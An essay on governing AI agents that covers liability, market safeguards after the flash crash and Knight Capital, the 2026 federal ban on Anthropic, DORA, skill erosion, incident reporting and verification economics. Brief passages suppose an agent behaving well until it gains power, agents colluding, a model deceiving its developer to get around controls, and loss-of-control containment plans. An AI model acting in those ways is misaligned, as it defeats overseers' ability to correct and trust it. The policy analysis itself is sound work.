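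Some of the bills mix this question with moral status. Missouri's *HB 1746* declares AI non-sentient and therefore denies it every form of legal personhood. People can sue companies, however, even though companies aren't sentient either. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) distinguish humans, who are natural persons and have rights because of what they are, from companies, which are juristic persons that the law invents for convenience. They trace the distinction to a 1250 commentary by Pope Innocent IV, which allowed that monasteries could hold some rights although they had no souls. Arbel and colleagues argue only for juristic personhood for AI, and say their case doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious.

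Hoel and Aguirre oppose the second kind too. They fear that companies run only by machines would steadily expand AI rights and erode human power. They would require human control, registration of AI systems, and records of AI decisions that a court can read. Arbel and colleagues reply that someone will profit from automation anyway, that governments can tax A-corps and redistribute the money, and that voters can keep AI out of critical sectors. Both sides support registration, so lawmakers could start there.

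### Whether losing money deters a model

Xu writes that nobody can fine an agent "in any meaningful way," but Arbel and colleagues disagree. They expect agents to respond to legal penalties in the same way that agents already respond to slow or expensive tools, by changing course. Their online simulation lets visitors change the legal consequences and see how a model's choices shift.

A simulation shows the model the penalty just as it decides. A real lawsuit may end a year after the canceled order, and the judgment affects the agent's next decision only if it is added to the agent's record. Luna, the agent managing Andon Market, overlooked even its own handbook because nothing had brought the handbook into its record.

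Losing money also doesn't change the model. If the gift-box company goes broke, the next A-corp that uses the same model starts with the same tendencies. Arbel and colleagues suggest that developers could train models on the results of whole A-corps, and they expect users to abandon models that bankrupt their companies. Both are plausible, but both rely on people, rather than the model, to respond to the loss.

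A more serious objection is that an agent might behave well until it had enough money and power to do harm. Arbel and colleagues answer that A-corps would at least hold their wealth where courts can see and seize it, and that other A-corps, which profit from a stable legal order, would have reason to help stop a rogue one. They promise a reply about single catastrophic harms but never give one. Damages deter an agent only if it will need resources later, so they would not deter one whose only task is about to end. Its owner would still want the company's money after that, which is a reason to put more of her own money at risk than limited liability would.

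## What stock markets built after automated trading failed

Damages and deposits give an owner a reason to be careful, but neither stops an agent that has already started doing harm. Stock markets have more experience with that problem than almost any other business, because programs have long traded there faster than people can follow. Most of those programs used fixed rules and had no AI model, but like agents, they could spend a great deal of their owners' money before anyone checked on them.

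### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

At 2:32 that afternoon, a fund manager began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the manager used a program that each minute sold contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If traders exchanged 100,000 contracts in one minute, it would sell 9,000 in the next. Heavy trading made the program sell faster, even when that trading was a reaction to its own sales.

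Berman (2010), of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, described investigators' findings in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*. Buyers' standing offers had shrunk from about 100,000 contracts on the morning of May 6 to about 1,000, and the price dropped 5% in roughly five minutes. A brief automatic pause on the Chicago exchange then stopped the contracts' price from falling further.

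The disruption then spread to individual shares, as many trading firms pulled out at different moments under their own rules for pausing on extreme days. Nobody would put up $25 million to buy Procter & Gamble shares at a 23% discount, so the price fell to 36% below its earlier level before recovering within minutes. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000, because the only offers left were placeholders that dealers never expected anyone to accept.

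The SEC's chair later testified that the exchanges had agreed that evening to cancel trades at prices at least 60% above or below the last price at 2:40. They canceled more than 20,000 trades. An investor who had sold at half the 2:40 price got nothing back, because a 50% drop didn't meet the threshold.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed stocks. On August 1, 2012, it lost more than $460 million on trades it made after a technician failed to copy new code to one server. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case, reconstructs the accident in detail.

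Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function in the router, called Power Peg, relied on a counter to stop sending orders once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

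In July 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital wrote new code for its order router so that it could take part in a New York Stock Exchange program starting on August 1. The new code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's on-off setting. The router ran on eight servers, and a technician did not install the new code on one of them. Knight did not require a second person to check the installation, so nobody noticed.

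The first warning came at about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, when an internal system began sending emails that named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled." It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

After the market opened, orders that reached the eighth server switched on Power Peg. Without its counter, it kept trading for customers whose orders were already complete. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the router. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit either, so employees had to remember it themselves. The screen also raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

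Knight's staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which let new orders activate Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in the roughly 45 minutes before Knight stopped it. By then, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made up more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

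The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings. The trading loss hurt Knight far more than the penalty, which was less than 3% of that loss. Knight's parent company merged with a rival within a year of the accident.

### Limits checked before each order

The SEC already had a rule against this kind of accident. It had adopted the market access rule in November 2010, and the rule had applied to Knight since July 2011. It covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers trade through their connection. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to reject:

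- orders that would take the broker or a customer over a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- orders with an unreasonable price or size, whether one at a time or added up over a short period;
- orders that look like duplicates.

The broker must keep these financial checks under its own direct and exclusive control. It can't exempt a hedge fund that uses a very fast program, or leave the fund to do the checks itself.

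Such a check could have limited Knight's losses. Its unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion after 45 minutes, or nearly $150 million a minute on average. At that pace, an automatic block at the account's $2 million limit would have stopped the router in about a second, and a $100 million limit would have stopped it in about 40 seconds. The SEC also faulted Knight for not comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A program can do that by detecting when a few hundred orders have become millions, without judging what a share is worth.

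The rule also requires the broker's chief executive to certify every year that the controls comply and that the broker has reviewed them, which gives the executive a reason to ask questions. Knight's chief executive signed in March 2012. Because of a drafting error, the certificate said only that Knight had "processes" to comply, which the SEC counted as a violation. The bigger problem was that the reviews behind the certificate had never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had received a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

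Compliance is fairly cheap. PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely* summarizes the SEC's estimate that about 500 brokers each spend 160 hours a year on the rule, plus about $20,500 on hardware and software. Using the SEC's figure for staff costs, the total is roughly $92,000 per broker.

A stop switch, meant for errors that get past these checks, blocks new orders from a program and usually cancels the ones still waiting. One of Knight's trading groups had an automatic switch that shut down certain strategies when they passed their profit-and-loss limits, but the router had none. Knight's technology staff also lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. An engineer who isn't sure she is allowed to shut down a router that handles 1% or more of US stock trading will probably try a repair first, so it helps to decide in advance when she should shut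 it down.

### Price bands and market-wide halts

A firm's stop switch protects that firm, but in the flash crash many firms stopped separately and left the market without buyers. Berman compared this to a stadium where half the crowd stands and half sits, so people can't see the field. The remedy was to make all firms pause at the same time.

In 2010, exchanges began a trial that paused trading in an individual stock if its price moved 10% within five minutes. They later replaced it with price bands, which prevent trades at extreme prices. For most large stocks, the band is normally 5% on either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $100, exchanges can't execute a trade below $95 or above $105. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes.

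Exchanges adopted market-wide halts earlier, in 1988, after the crash of October 1987, and have changed the thresholds several times. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) explains the current version. Every second, a computer compares the S&P 500 with the previous day's close. A fall of 7% stops trading in all US stocks and stock options for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it for another 15. Neither halt applies from 3:25 p.m. until the market closes. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day.

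Before 2020, a market-wide halt had happened only once, in 1997. Then the pandemic caused four in ten days.

| Date in March 2020 | Halt began | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34 a.m. | Down 7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35 a.m. | Down 9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30 a.m., one second after the opening | Down 12% |
| 18 | 12:56 p.m. | Down 5.2% |

On three of the four days, the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt. That isn't a failure, because a halt is meant to give people time to think, and investors had good reason to believe companies were worth less.

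The mechanics of the halts worked well. Trading in more than 9,000 stocks and funds stopped on time, and every stock in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The weakest part was a manual step at the Chicago futures exchange, where staff waited to hear about each halt on a conference call. They stopped trading about a minute late, by which time traders had exchanged some 4,400 contracts. The system is tested four times a year.

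### Whether a halt makes people sell

The working group concluded that the halts calmed the market without doing harm. Its members were the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator, advised by large trading firms, so they were judging their own system. In *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, the World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, also judged the halts a success. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* had more mixed findings. Prices swung more and trading costs rose just after markets reopened, but investors also traded more and, in particular, bought more of the hardest-hit stocks.

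Critics worry more about the minutes before a halt. Suppose the index is down 6% and an investor needs cash this afternoon. She won't be able to sell if the market stops, so she sells now. Others do the same, and their sales push the index closer to the 7% drop that triggers a halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model of the effect and examines trading in E-Mini contracts. The data, from 2013 to 2020, fit the model, according to Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. Price swings and trading volume grew as the market approached a halt, and the swings grew faster the closer it got.

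Prices also tend to swing more in a steep fall when no halt is near, so it is hard to tell how much of this the halt causes. A more striking example is China, which in January 2016 introduced a halt at a fall of only 5%, although its market had larger everyday swings than the American one. The halt was triggered on two of its first four days, and China quickly abolished it. Chen would set thresholds based on how much a market normally moves and would look for direct signs that trading has broken down. He saw no obvious signs of that in March 2020 and suspects the market would have managed without the halts. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes triggering halts by the size of price swings instead of the price level, which weakens the magnet effect in its model.

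### What regulators expect from AI traders

The Bank of England has said the most about AI agents in markets, and its view has changed quickly. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee accused regulators of a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank disagreed, and said in April that it was testing whether AI agents would all trade the same way at once, known as herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

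The Bank's deputy governor, Breeden (2026), went further in June, warning in *Agents of change* that agents responding alike to the same trigger could make a crisis worse, and that firms probably can't count on a person to oversee everything an agent does. She raised the possibility of a switch that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Before that, the Bank had insisted for years that its existing rules were enough (Seers, 2026). By November, Hall was warning that trading agents might collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026).

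These warnings are about the future. Breeden said that trading firms were mostly using autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. Traders interviewed in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships to protect their jobs for a while, though they have a personal stake in believing this. Other regulators have different priorities. *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026) reports that international, American and Canadian bodies warned about high share prices, borrowing by small investors and cyberattacks.

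The fear of herding is reasonable. In the 2010 flash crash, trading firms with different programs each decided it was prudent to withdraw, and together they left almost no buyers. Agents built on the same model might all withdraw in the same second. Stricter stop switches at each firm could make that worse, so halts that apply to all firms at once would matter more.

A switch that stops only faulty AI would be harder to build than the existing halts. An American halt is triggered by a 7% fall, whether people or programs caused it. To stop one model, an exchange would have to know which orders came from it, so brokers would have to label them. After the flash crash, the SEC's staff needed about three months to gather the exchanges' stock trading records into one database.

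### What carries over to other work

The most useful part of the market access rule is that it makes brokers responsible for checking orders, even when a customer wrote the program that sends them, because brokers control the connection to the exchange. For AI agents, the equivalent would be the bank that sends an agent's payments or the hosting company that carries out its commands. Railway voluntarily took on some of this role when it began delaying deletions made through its API. A law could require every such company to take on this role, which would protect counterparties even from deployers who had never thought about limits.

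The wholesaler's agent pays 1,000 supplier invoices a month, about 50 each working day. Its bank could refuse a second payment for the same invoice number and freeze the account if a day's payments came to more than twice the usual total. Those checks would catch a payment program stuck in a loop like Knight's. They would miss a single $4,200 payment to the wrong supplier, because it would neither repeat an invoice number nor push the day's total over the limit.

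Before anyone restarted the agent, staff would also have to find out which payments had gone through, or it might send some twice. The Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a research paper that sets no policy, lists finishing interrupted tasks and reconciling the results as part of recovery.

The market-wide controls transfer less well to AI agents. They need a number, such as a share price, that everyone accepts and that changes within seconds of something going wrong. No such number would have shown that Luna was ignoring a worker's lateness at Andon Market. If an update to a popular model made agents in 10,000 shops order too much stock, each owner would see only one strange delivery. Card companies might eventually notice more refunds and disputes, but customers can take weeks to complain.

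Exchanges can also cancel trades because they hold a record of both sides and their members accept the cancellation rules in advance. They use this power sparingly, and in 2010 they let sales at half price stand. Two companies whose AI agents trade by email have no such arrangement unless they write one into a contract.

Nobody can pause all agents either, because they run on many companies' computers. A developer comes closest, since it could withdraw a faulty model from all its customers. But that could do more harm than a 15-minute trading halt, which does most shareholders little harm because they still own the same shares afterward. If a developer suddenly switched off a model that controls a cold store for medicines, the medicines would spoil unless an ordinary thermostat took over.

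## Losing the model supplier

Users can also lose access to a model for political reasons. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every US federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Dozens of government offices lost the same supplier at once, though nothing was wrong with the company's Claude models. The offices' records show how prepared they were.

### The order to stop using Claude

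The order followed a contract dispute. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but also mentioned a six-month phase-out. *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) says the six months cover civilian agencies as well as classified work, while *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic* (Ma, 2026) describes them as time for the Pentagon. Several civilian agencies didn't wait. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the rest of the government, announced the same day that it was removing Anthropic from its AI platform and its main list of approved suppliers.

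How hard it was to switch depended on what an agency had built. According to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*, about 100 Treasury engineers who used Claude for coding moved easily to tools from OpenAI and Google. The State Department had designed its internal chatbot, StateChat, to work with several models, so it could switch within days. But the substitute was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose training data ended in May 2024, 13 months earlier than Claude's. Defense One's *StateChat users move to older AI model as State dumps Anthropic* (2026) reports that staff who had built their own tools on Claude had to move them by March 6, a week after the order. NASA had two chatbots based on Claude, one of them still in planning, and no obvious replacement for either.

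The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) turned off its general access to Claude and urged employees to use ChatGPT or Gemini instead, according to Geo News' *US State Department switches to OpenAI*. HHS told its divisions only afterward to find out which of their other systems depended on Anthropic and what could replace them, though this work is much easier to do before the supplier has gone.

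The government as a whole didn't know where it was using Claude. FedScoop read the AI inventories of 20 agencies and found that about half mentioned Claude or Anthropic, which it considered almost certainly an undercount. Treasury's inventory didn't mention Claude. The Department of Veterans Affairs listed an Andesite AI security tool that used Claude through Amazon's cloud, so an official looking for contracts with Anthropic would have missed it.

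The Pentagon needed the most time. On March 6 its chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by September 2, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On September 10 the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said about 90% of the classified work had moved (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reports that by October 5 the BBC had learned that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

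Michael said that, whatever one thought of the dispute, it was a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model." He also said that military users preferred the replacements. He had written the memo that justified the ban, so he was unlikely to say otherwise, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of the models on the same military tasks.

### How the courts divided the government

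Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026) reports that a federal judge in California paused the ban on March 26 but gave the government seven days to appeal. GSA then restored Anthropic's models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued its final ruling on August 27 in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing its views, though she noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

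The D.C. Circuit upheld a separate Pentagon ban, based on a different law, by two votes to one on September 25. The majority accepted that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude to refuse national security work, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). A bipartisan group of former officials has warned that the decision will "threaten all defense contractors," Vincent reported in October. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

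The Pentagon has removed Claude while civilian agencies are buying more of it. On October 27, GSA announced a new agreement that gives all federal agencies a 40% discount (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). A week earlier, HHS had said it would give Anthropic an interim contract without competition, saying only Claude could meet its needs. Those needs included chat, drafting and summaries, which many models can do. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar, thinks HHS's notice amounts to an admission of dependence (quoted in Alder, 2026, *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*). Seven months before the notice, HHS had told its divisions to look for alternatives.

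Private companies also had to guess how far the ban reached. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth first barred military contractors from all business with Anthropic, including non-military business. Government lawyers later told the California court that contractors could keep using Claude for non-military work, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. A contractor that obeyed the original announcement within a week might have removed systems it was allowed to keep.

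This withdrawal was easy in some ways, because other developers' models kept working and much of the known civilian use was chat, drafting and coding, which employees could continue more slowly without help. Losing an agent that does the whole job would be more disruptive. A technical failure also comes without notice and can disable the backup too. On November 18, 2025, a fault at the internet company Cloudflare made both ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many users, so a company that kept one as the backup for the other could have lost both that morning.

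### What EU banks and insurers have to prepare

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which began to apply in January 2025, requires banks and insurers to plan for the loss of technology suppliers. It covers digital services in general, including AI models used over the internet. Its strictest rules apply to services that support a "critical or important" function, meaning one whose failure would seriously damage the firm's finances, its service to customers or its compliance with the law. For an insurer, paying claims would surely qualify.

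The firm must keep a register of all its contracts for technology services and make it available to its supervisor. For critical or important functions, the register must also include the subcontractors that the service depends on. An entry for a tool like the one at Veterans Affairs would therefore list Andesite, Amazon and Anthropic.

Most firms must test their continuity plans at least once a year. Detailed rules under the act list the scenarios firms should consider, such as the failure of a supplier and political instability in the supplier's home country. Before 2026, a European bank with a supplier in San Francisco might have skipped the second scenario.

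A firm also needs an exit plan for each service that supports a critical or important function. The plan must identify an alternative and explain how the firm would move the work and the data there, or take them back in-house, without interrupting its business. The contract must provide for a transition period in which the old supplier keeps providing the service. That clause is useful in a commercial dispute, but it can't bind a government that bans the supplier, and a bankrupt supplier may be unable to honor it.

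DORA also lets European authorities supervise the suppliers themselves if enough of the financial system depends on them. The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, has 19 companies. It includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Banks can get models through all three cloud businesses, so supervisors may be able to inspect the company that delivers a model but not the one that trained it, except where Google does both.

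The supervisors can demand information, inspect a critical supplier and recommend changes. They can fine it for withholding information but can't force it to follow a recommendation. As a last resort, national authorities can order banks and insurers to suspend their use of the supplier. That would be the kind of sudden withdrawal DORA requires firms to prepare for, so the authorities would first need to know how many firms could cope. The registers should help, since they can show when a dozen insurers with different software vendors all depend on one model.

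### An insurer whose claims model disappears

A hypothetical home insurer in Dublin receives 400 claims each working day. About 40 are urgent, such as one from a family with a flooded kitchen and no heating. One model reads the claims, checks the policies and decides what to pay, and a few employees handle complaints. One Tuesday morning the model stops responding.

The insurer's exit plan names a second model, but someone has to test that model on the same work before the insurer can know whether it is good enough. The insurer could give both models the documents from 500 closed claims for which it knows the right outcome. If the second model gets ten wrong, its true error rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 3.6%. A test of this size can rule out a bad substitute, but it can't show that a decent one is as good as the original. The insurer would also need to repeat the test whenever either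 model changes. Instructions that staff have adjusted for two years to suit one model may work poorly with another, so the second model probably needs its own.

The insurer would do better to send the second model 20 real claims a day all year, so that its access, permissions and instructions already work on that Tuesday. The second model should come from another developer and run on another company's cloud. The insurer should also reserve capacity in the contract, because the first model's other customers will be looking for a replacement the same morning.

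The second model also needs a record of where each case stands. The first one may have requested a report from a plumber and promised a customer an answer by Thursday. If that information exists only in a conversation history on the vendor's servers, both the substitute and the customer have to start again. The insurer should write every request, promise and decision to its own database as it happens, in a format that a person or any model can read. An export at the end of the contract would come too late, for the same reason PocketOS needed a backup outside Railway.

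The insurer may still have to rely on people for a few days. Its ability to do so depends on how long ago it handed the work over to AI models. The figures in this table are invented.

| Time since the model took over | Staff who can handle claims | Claims each can handle in a day | Total | Claims left waiting each day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 400 | 0 |
| Two years | 10 | 16 | 160 | 240 |
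| Five years | 4 | 12 | 48 | 352 |

After two years, the staff could handle all the urgent claims and some of the rest. After five, they could barely handle the urgent ones, and only if somebody had already worked out how to identify the 40 urgent claims among the 400.

By the same figures, switching off a model that still works but has a fault becomes more disruptive every year. Suppose a manager finds that the model wrongly rejects eight claims a day. In the first week, she could switch it off and lose only time. Five years later, switching it off to stop those eight errors would leave 352 customers a day without an answer, so she will probably keep it running while someone looks for a fix.

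### Evidence that skills fade

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) examines a case much like the insurer's. An accounting firm had relied for years on software for fixed-asset accounting, which tracks what equipment and buildings are worth as they age. When the firm gave up the software, employees discovered that they no longer understood the work well enough to do it themselves. Neither they nor their managers had noticed the loss, because the software had kept producing acceptable results. This is a single firm, but it discovered the problem only after giving up the software, which is worrying for any organization whose fallback plan is to have staff do the work manually.

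Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They counted only examinations done without the AI. Experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months after. But the study didn't assign patients at random, so differences between the two groups of patients, or a heavier workload, could explain part of the drop.

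Some skills fade more than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand flying was a little rusty but mostly fine. They had more trouble keeping track of the plane's position without a map display and recognizing a failed instrument. If claims work is similar, the insurer's staff will remember how to fill in the forms but lose the ability to sense when something about a claim is wrong.

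None of this evidence shows how fast claims handlers lose their skill, and the invented figures in the table could be too pessimistic. The insurer could measure its own rate cheaply by withholding 20 claims a day from the model and giving them to one person. If ten employees took turns, each would get a day of practice every two weeks, for roughly the cost of one salary. Their decisions would also supply new cases for testing both models. It is unknown whether one day in ten is enough practice, but if the number of claims they could handle in a day fell, a manager would at least see it before she had to rely on them.

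### Who finds out that a model is dangerous

The insurer's plan starts when somebody notices a problem. With a dangerous fault in the model itself, the developer may be the first to know. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Four kinds of incident count:

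- unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law limits to certain dangers, such as AI-assisted weapons, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in one incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

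SB 53 deals with disasters, which is a reasonable place for a law to start. Its list of reportable incidents does not include an outage or an update that makes a model reject valid claims at a thousand insurers. The break-ins that OpenAI disclosed in July would probably count only if a model had deceived the company, someone had been hurt, or the damage had been enormous. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only an anonymized annual summary, beginning in 2027. The insurer in Dublin could therefore go on using a model for months after its developer had reported an incident involving it.

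DORA requires faster reporting, and the reports come from deployers rather than developers. A bank or insurer has to notify its supervisor of a major technology incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. If three insurers did so on the same day, the supervisor could check their registers, see that they shared a model and warn other firms. California doesn't collect this information from deployers because SB 53 applies only to developers.

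### Plans for a loss of control

In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) recommend that developers prepare a range of responses for a model that turns out to be dangerous after release, from blocking certain users or functions to withdrawing it completely. They also recommend that developers keep control over access to their models and get customers to agree in advance that a model may be restricted or withdrawn. This agreement matters to the insurer because it shows that the customer was told to prepare for a shutdown.

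Governments would have to act if the developer couldn't. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the research institute RAND, divides the task into detecting the problem, escalating it to people with authority, and containing it. Escalation may be the easiest to improve, since it mostly requires agreed thresholds and a list of people to call. Containment gets very hard once copies of a model are running on computers around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, 2025) considers drastic options for that case, such as shutting down the internet or setting off an electromagnetic pulse to destroy electronics. These options could do terrible damage and might still fail, which is a strong reason to act while a model is still on known servers.

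The Pentagon case shows a conflict in these plans. A developer that can withdraw its model can protect the public if the model becomes dangerous, but the customer then depends on the developer's goodwill. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" for the Claude models the military used. Bot Mutiny reports that this did not reassure the majority, because Anthropic would still shape the behavior of each new version through training. If Anthropic had no kill switch, it also could not have stopped those models in an emergency. The Pentagon would have had to stop them, and it took more than six months to remove a model it had already declared a threat.

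## When AI does most of the work and people cannot check it

The Dublin insurer could test a replacement model because it still had experienced staff and 500 closed claims with known outcomes. An economy in which AI does most of the work might have too few experienced people, and for many tasks nobody would know the right outcome for years. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models such an economy mathematically. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the mental work people do. The paper argues that once this work is cheap, the scarce resource will be verification. Verification means checking whether an agent's work is what somebody wanted, not just whether it scored well on a measure.

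### The cost of doing a task and the cost of checking it

Their first formula gives the cost of having an agent do a task:

cost to automate = complexity ÷ (computing power × (public knowledge + private knowledge))

Private knowledge includes a firm's own records and its experts' corrections of earlier work. In an invented example, complexity is 12,000, computing power is 5, public knowledge is 15 and private knowledge is 5, so the agent costs 12,000 ÷ (5 × (15 + 5)), or $120. A firm that can hire a person for $100 will do so. If computing power doubles, the agent costs $60 and the firm will use it instead.

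The second formula gives the cost of checking the result:

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until errors show ÷ expertise

Suppose an expert earns $100 an hour, scores 10 on a scale of expertise, and works for a firm that will spend at most $500 on checking one task. If errors show within 0.1 hours, as when a program fails to run, checking costs 100 × 0.1 ÷ 10, or $1. If errors take 1,000 hours to show, as when a badly designed drain fails in the first heavy rain, checking costs $10,000, and the firm leaves the task unchecked. The firm can afford to check any task whose errors show within 50 hours.

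The $10,000 is the cost of waiting, not payment for 1,000 hours of inspection. Catalini and colleagues count the wait as a cost because whoever approves the drain remains responsible for it until it is known to work. They divide by expertise because an experienced engineer can often foresee the failure without waiting for rain.

I would be wary of this part of the theory.

A lawyer can spend two hours on a contract and find a clause that would have caused a dispute five years later. The formula leaves out both those two hours and the risk that remains after them. The $10,000 is closer to the price of a guarantee than of an inspection, so the formula probably exaggerates the cost of checking slow tasks that experts can inspect well.

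Every task falls into one of four groups, depending on whether each of the two costs is above or below what a firm is willing to pay. The table shows these groups for an invented economy with 100 equally important tasks.

| | People can afford to check it | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| An agent is cheaper than a person | 40 | 20 |
| A person is cheaper than an agent | 30 | 10 |

The verifiable share is the 40 tasks that agents do and people can check. Catalini and colleagues count only this work by agents as productive. They also define a "measurability gap," the number of tasks agents can do cheaply minus the number people can afford to check. Here the gap is 60 minus 70, or −10, even though agents do 20 tasks that nobody checks. It is negative only because people can also check 30 tasks that agents don't do. The economists acknowledge this and say that the danger comes from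 the 20 unchecked tasks. If agents became cheap enough to do all 100 tasks, people could still check only 70, leaving 30 unchecked.

### Why a firm uses an agent it can't check

Suppose an engineer would design the drain for $3,000 without mistakes. An agent would do it for $10, but with a 5% chance of a flaw that floods the neighbors and causes $100,000 of damage. The firm expects to pay only a tenth of any damage, because the neighbors may never trace the flood to the design or may not be able to afford a lawsuit.

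| | Engineer | Agent, unchecked | Agent, checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work and checking | $3,000 | $10 | $10,010 |
| Average damage the firm pays for | $0 | $500 | $0 |
| Average damage the neighbors bear | $0 | $4,500 | $0 |
| Total cost to the firm | $3,000 | $510 | $10,010 |
| Total cost to everyone | $3,000 | $5,010 | $10,010 |

The unchecked agent saves the firm $2,490 and costs the neighbors an average of $4,500. A careful competitor that still pays an engineer will struggle to match the firm's prices.

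Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Catalini and colleagues call the externality from AI work that people cannot check a "Trojan Horse," because the work looks sound when it arrives. One of their examples is a tutoring program that keeps students happy by giving them the answers. Another is a hedge fund whose steady returns hide a small risk of collapse. Both add to measured economic output until somebody discovers the problem.

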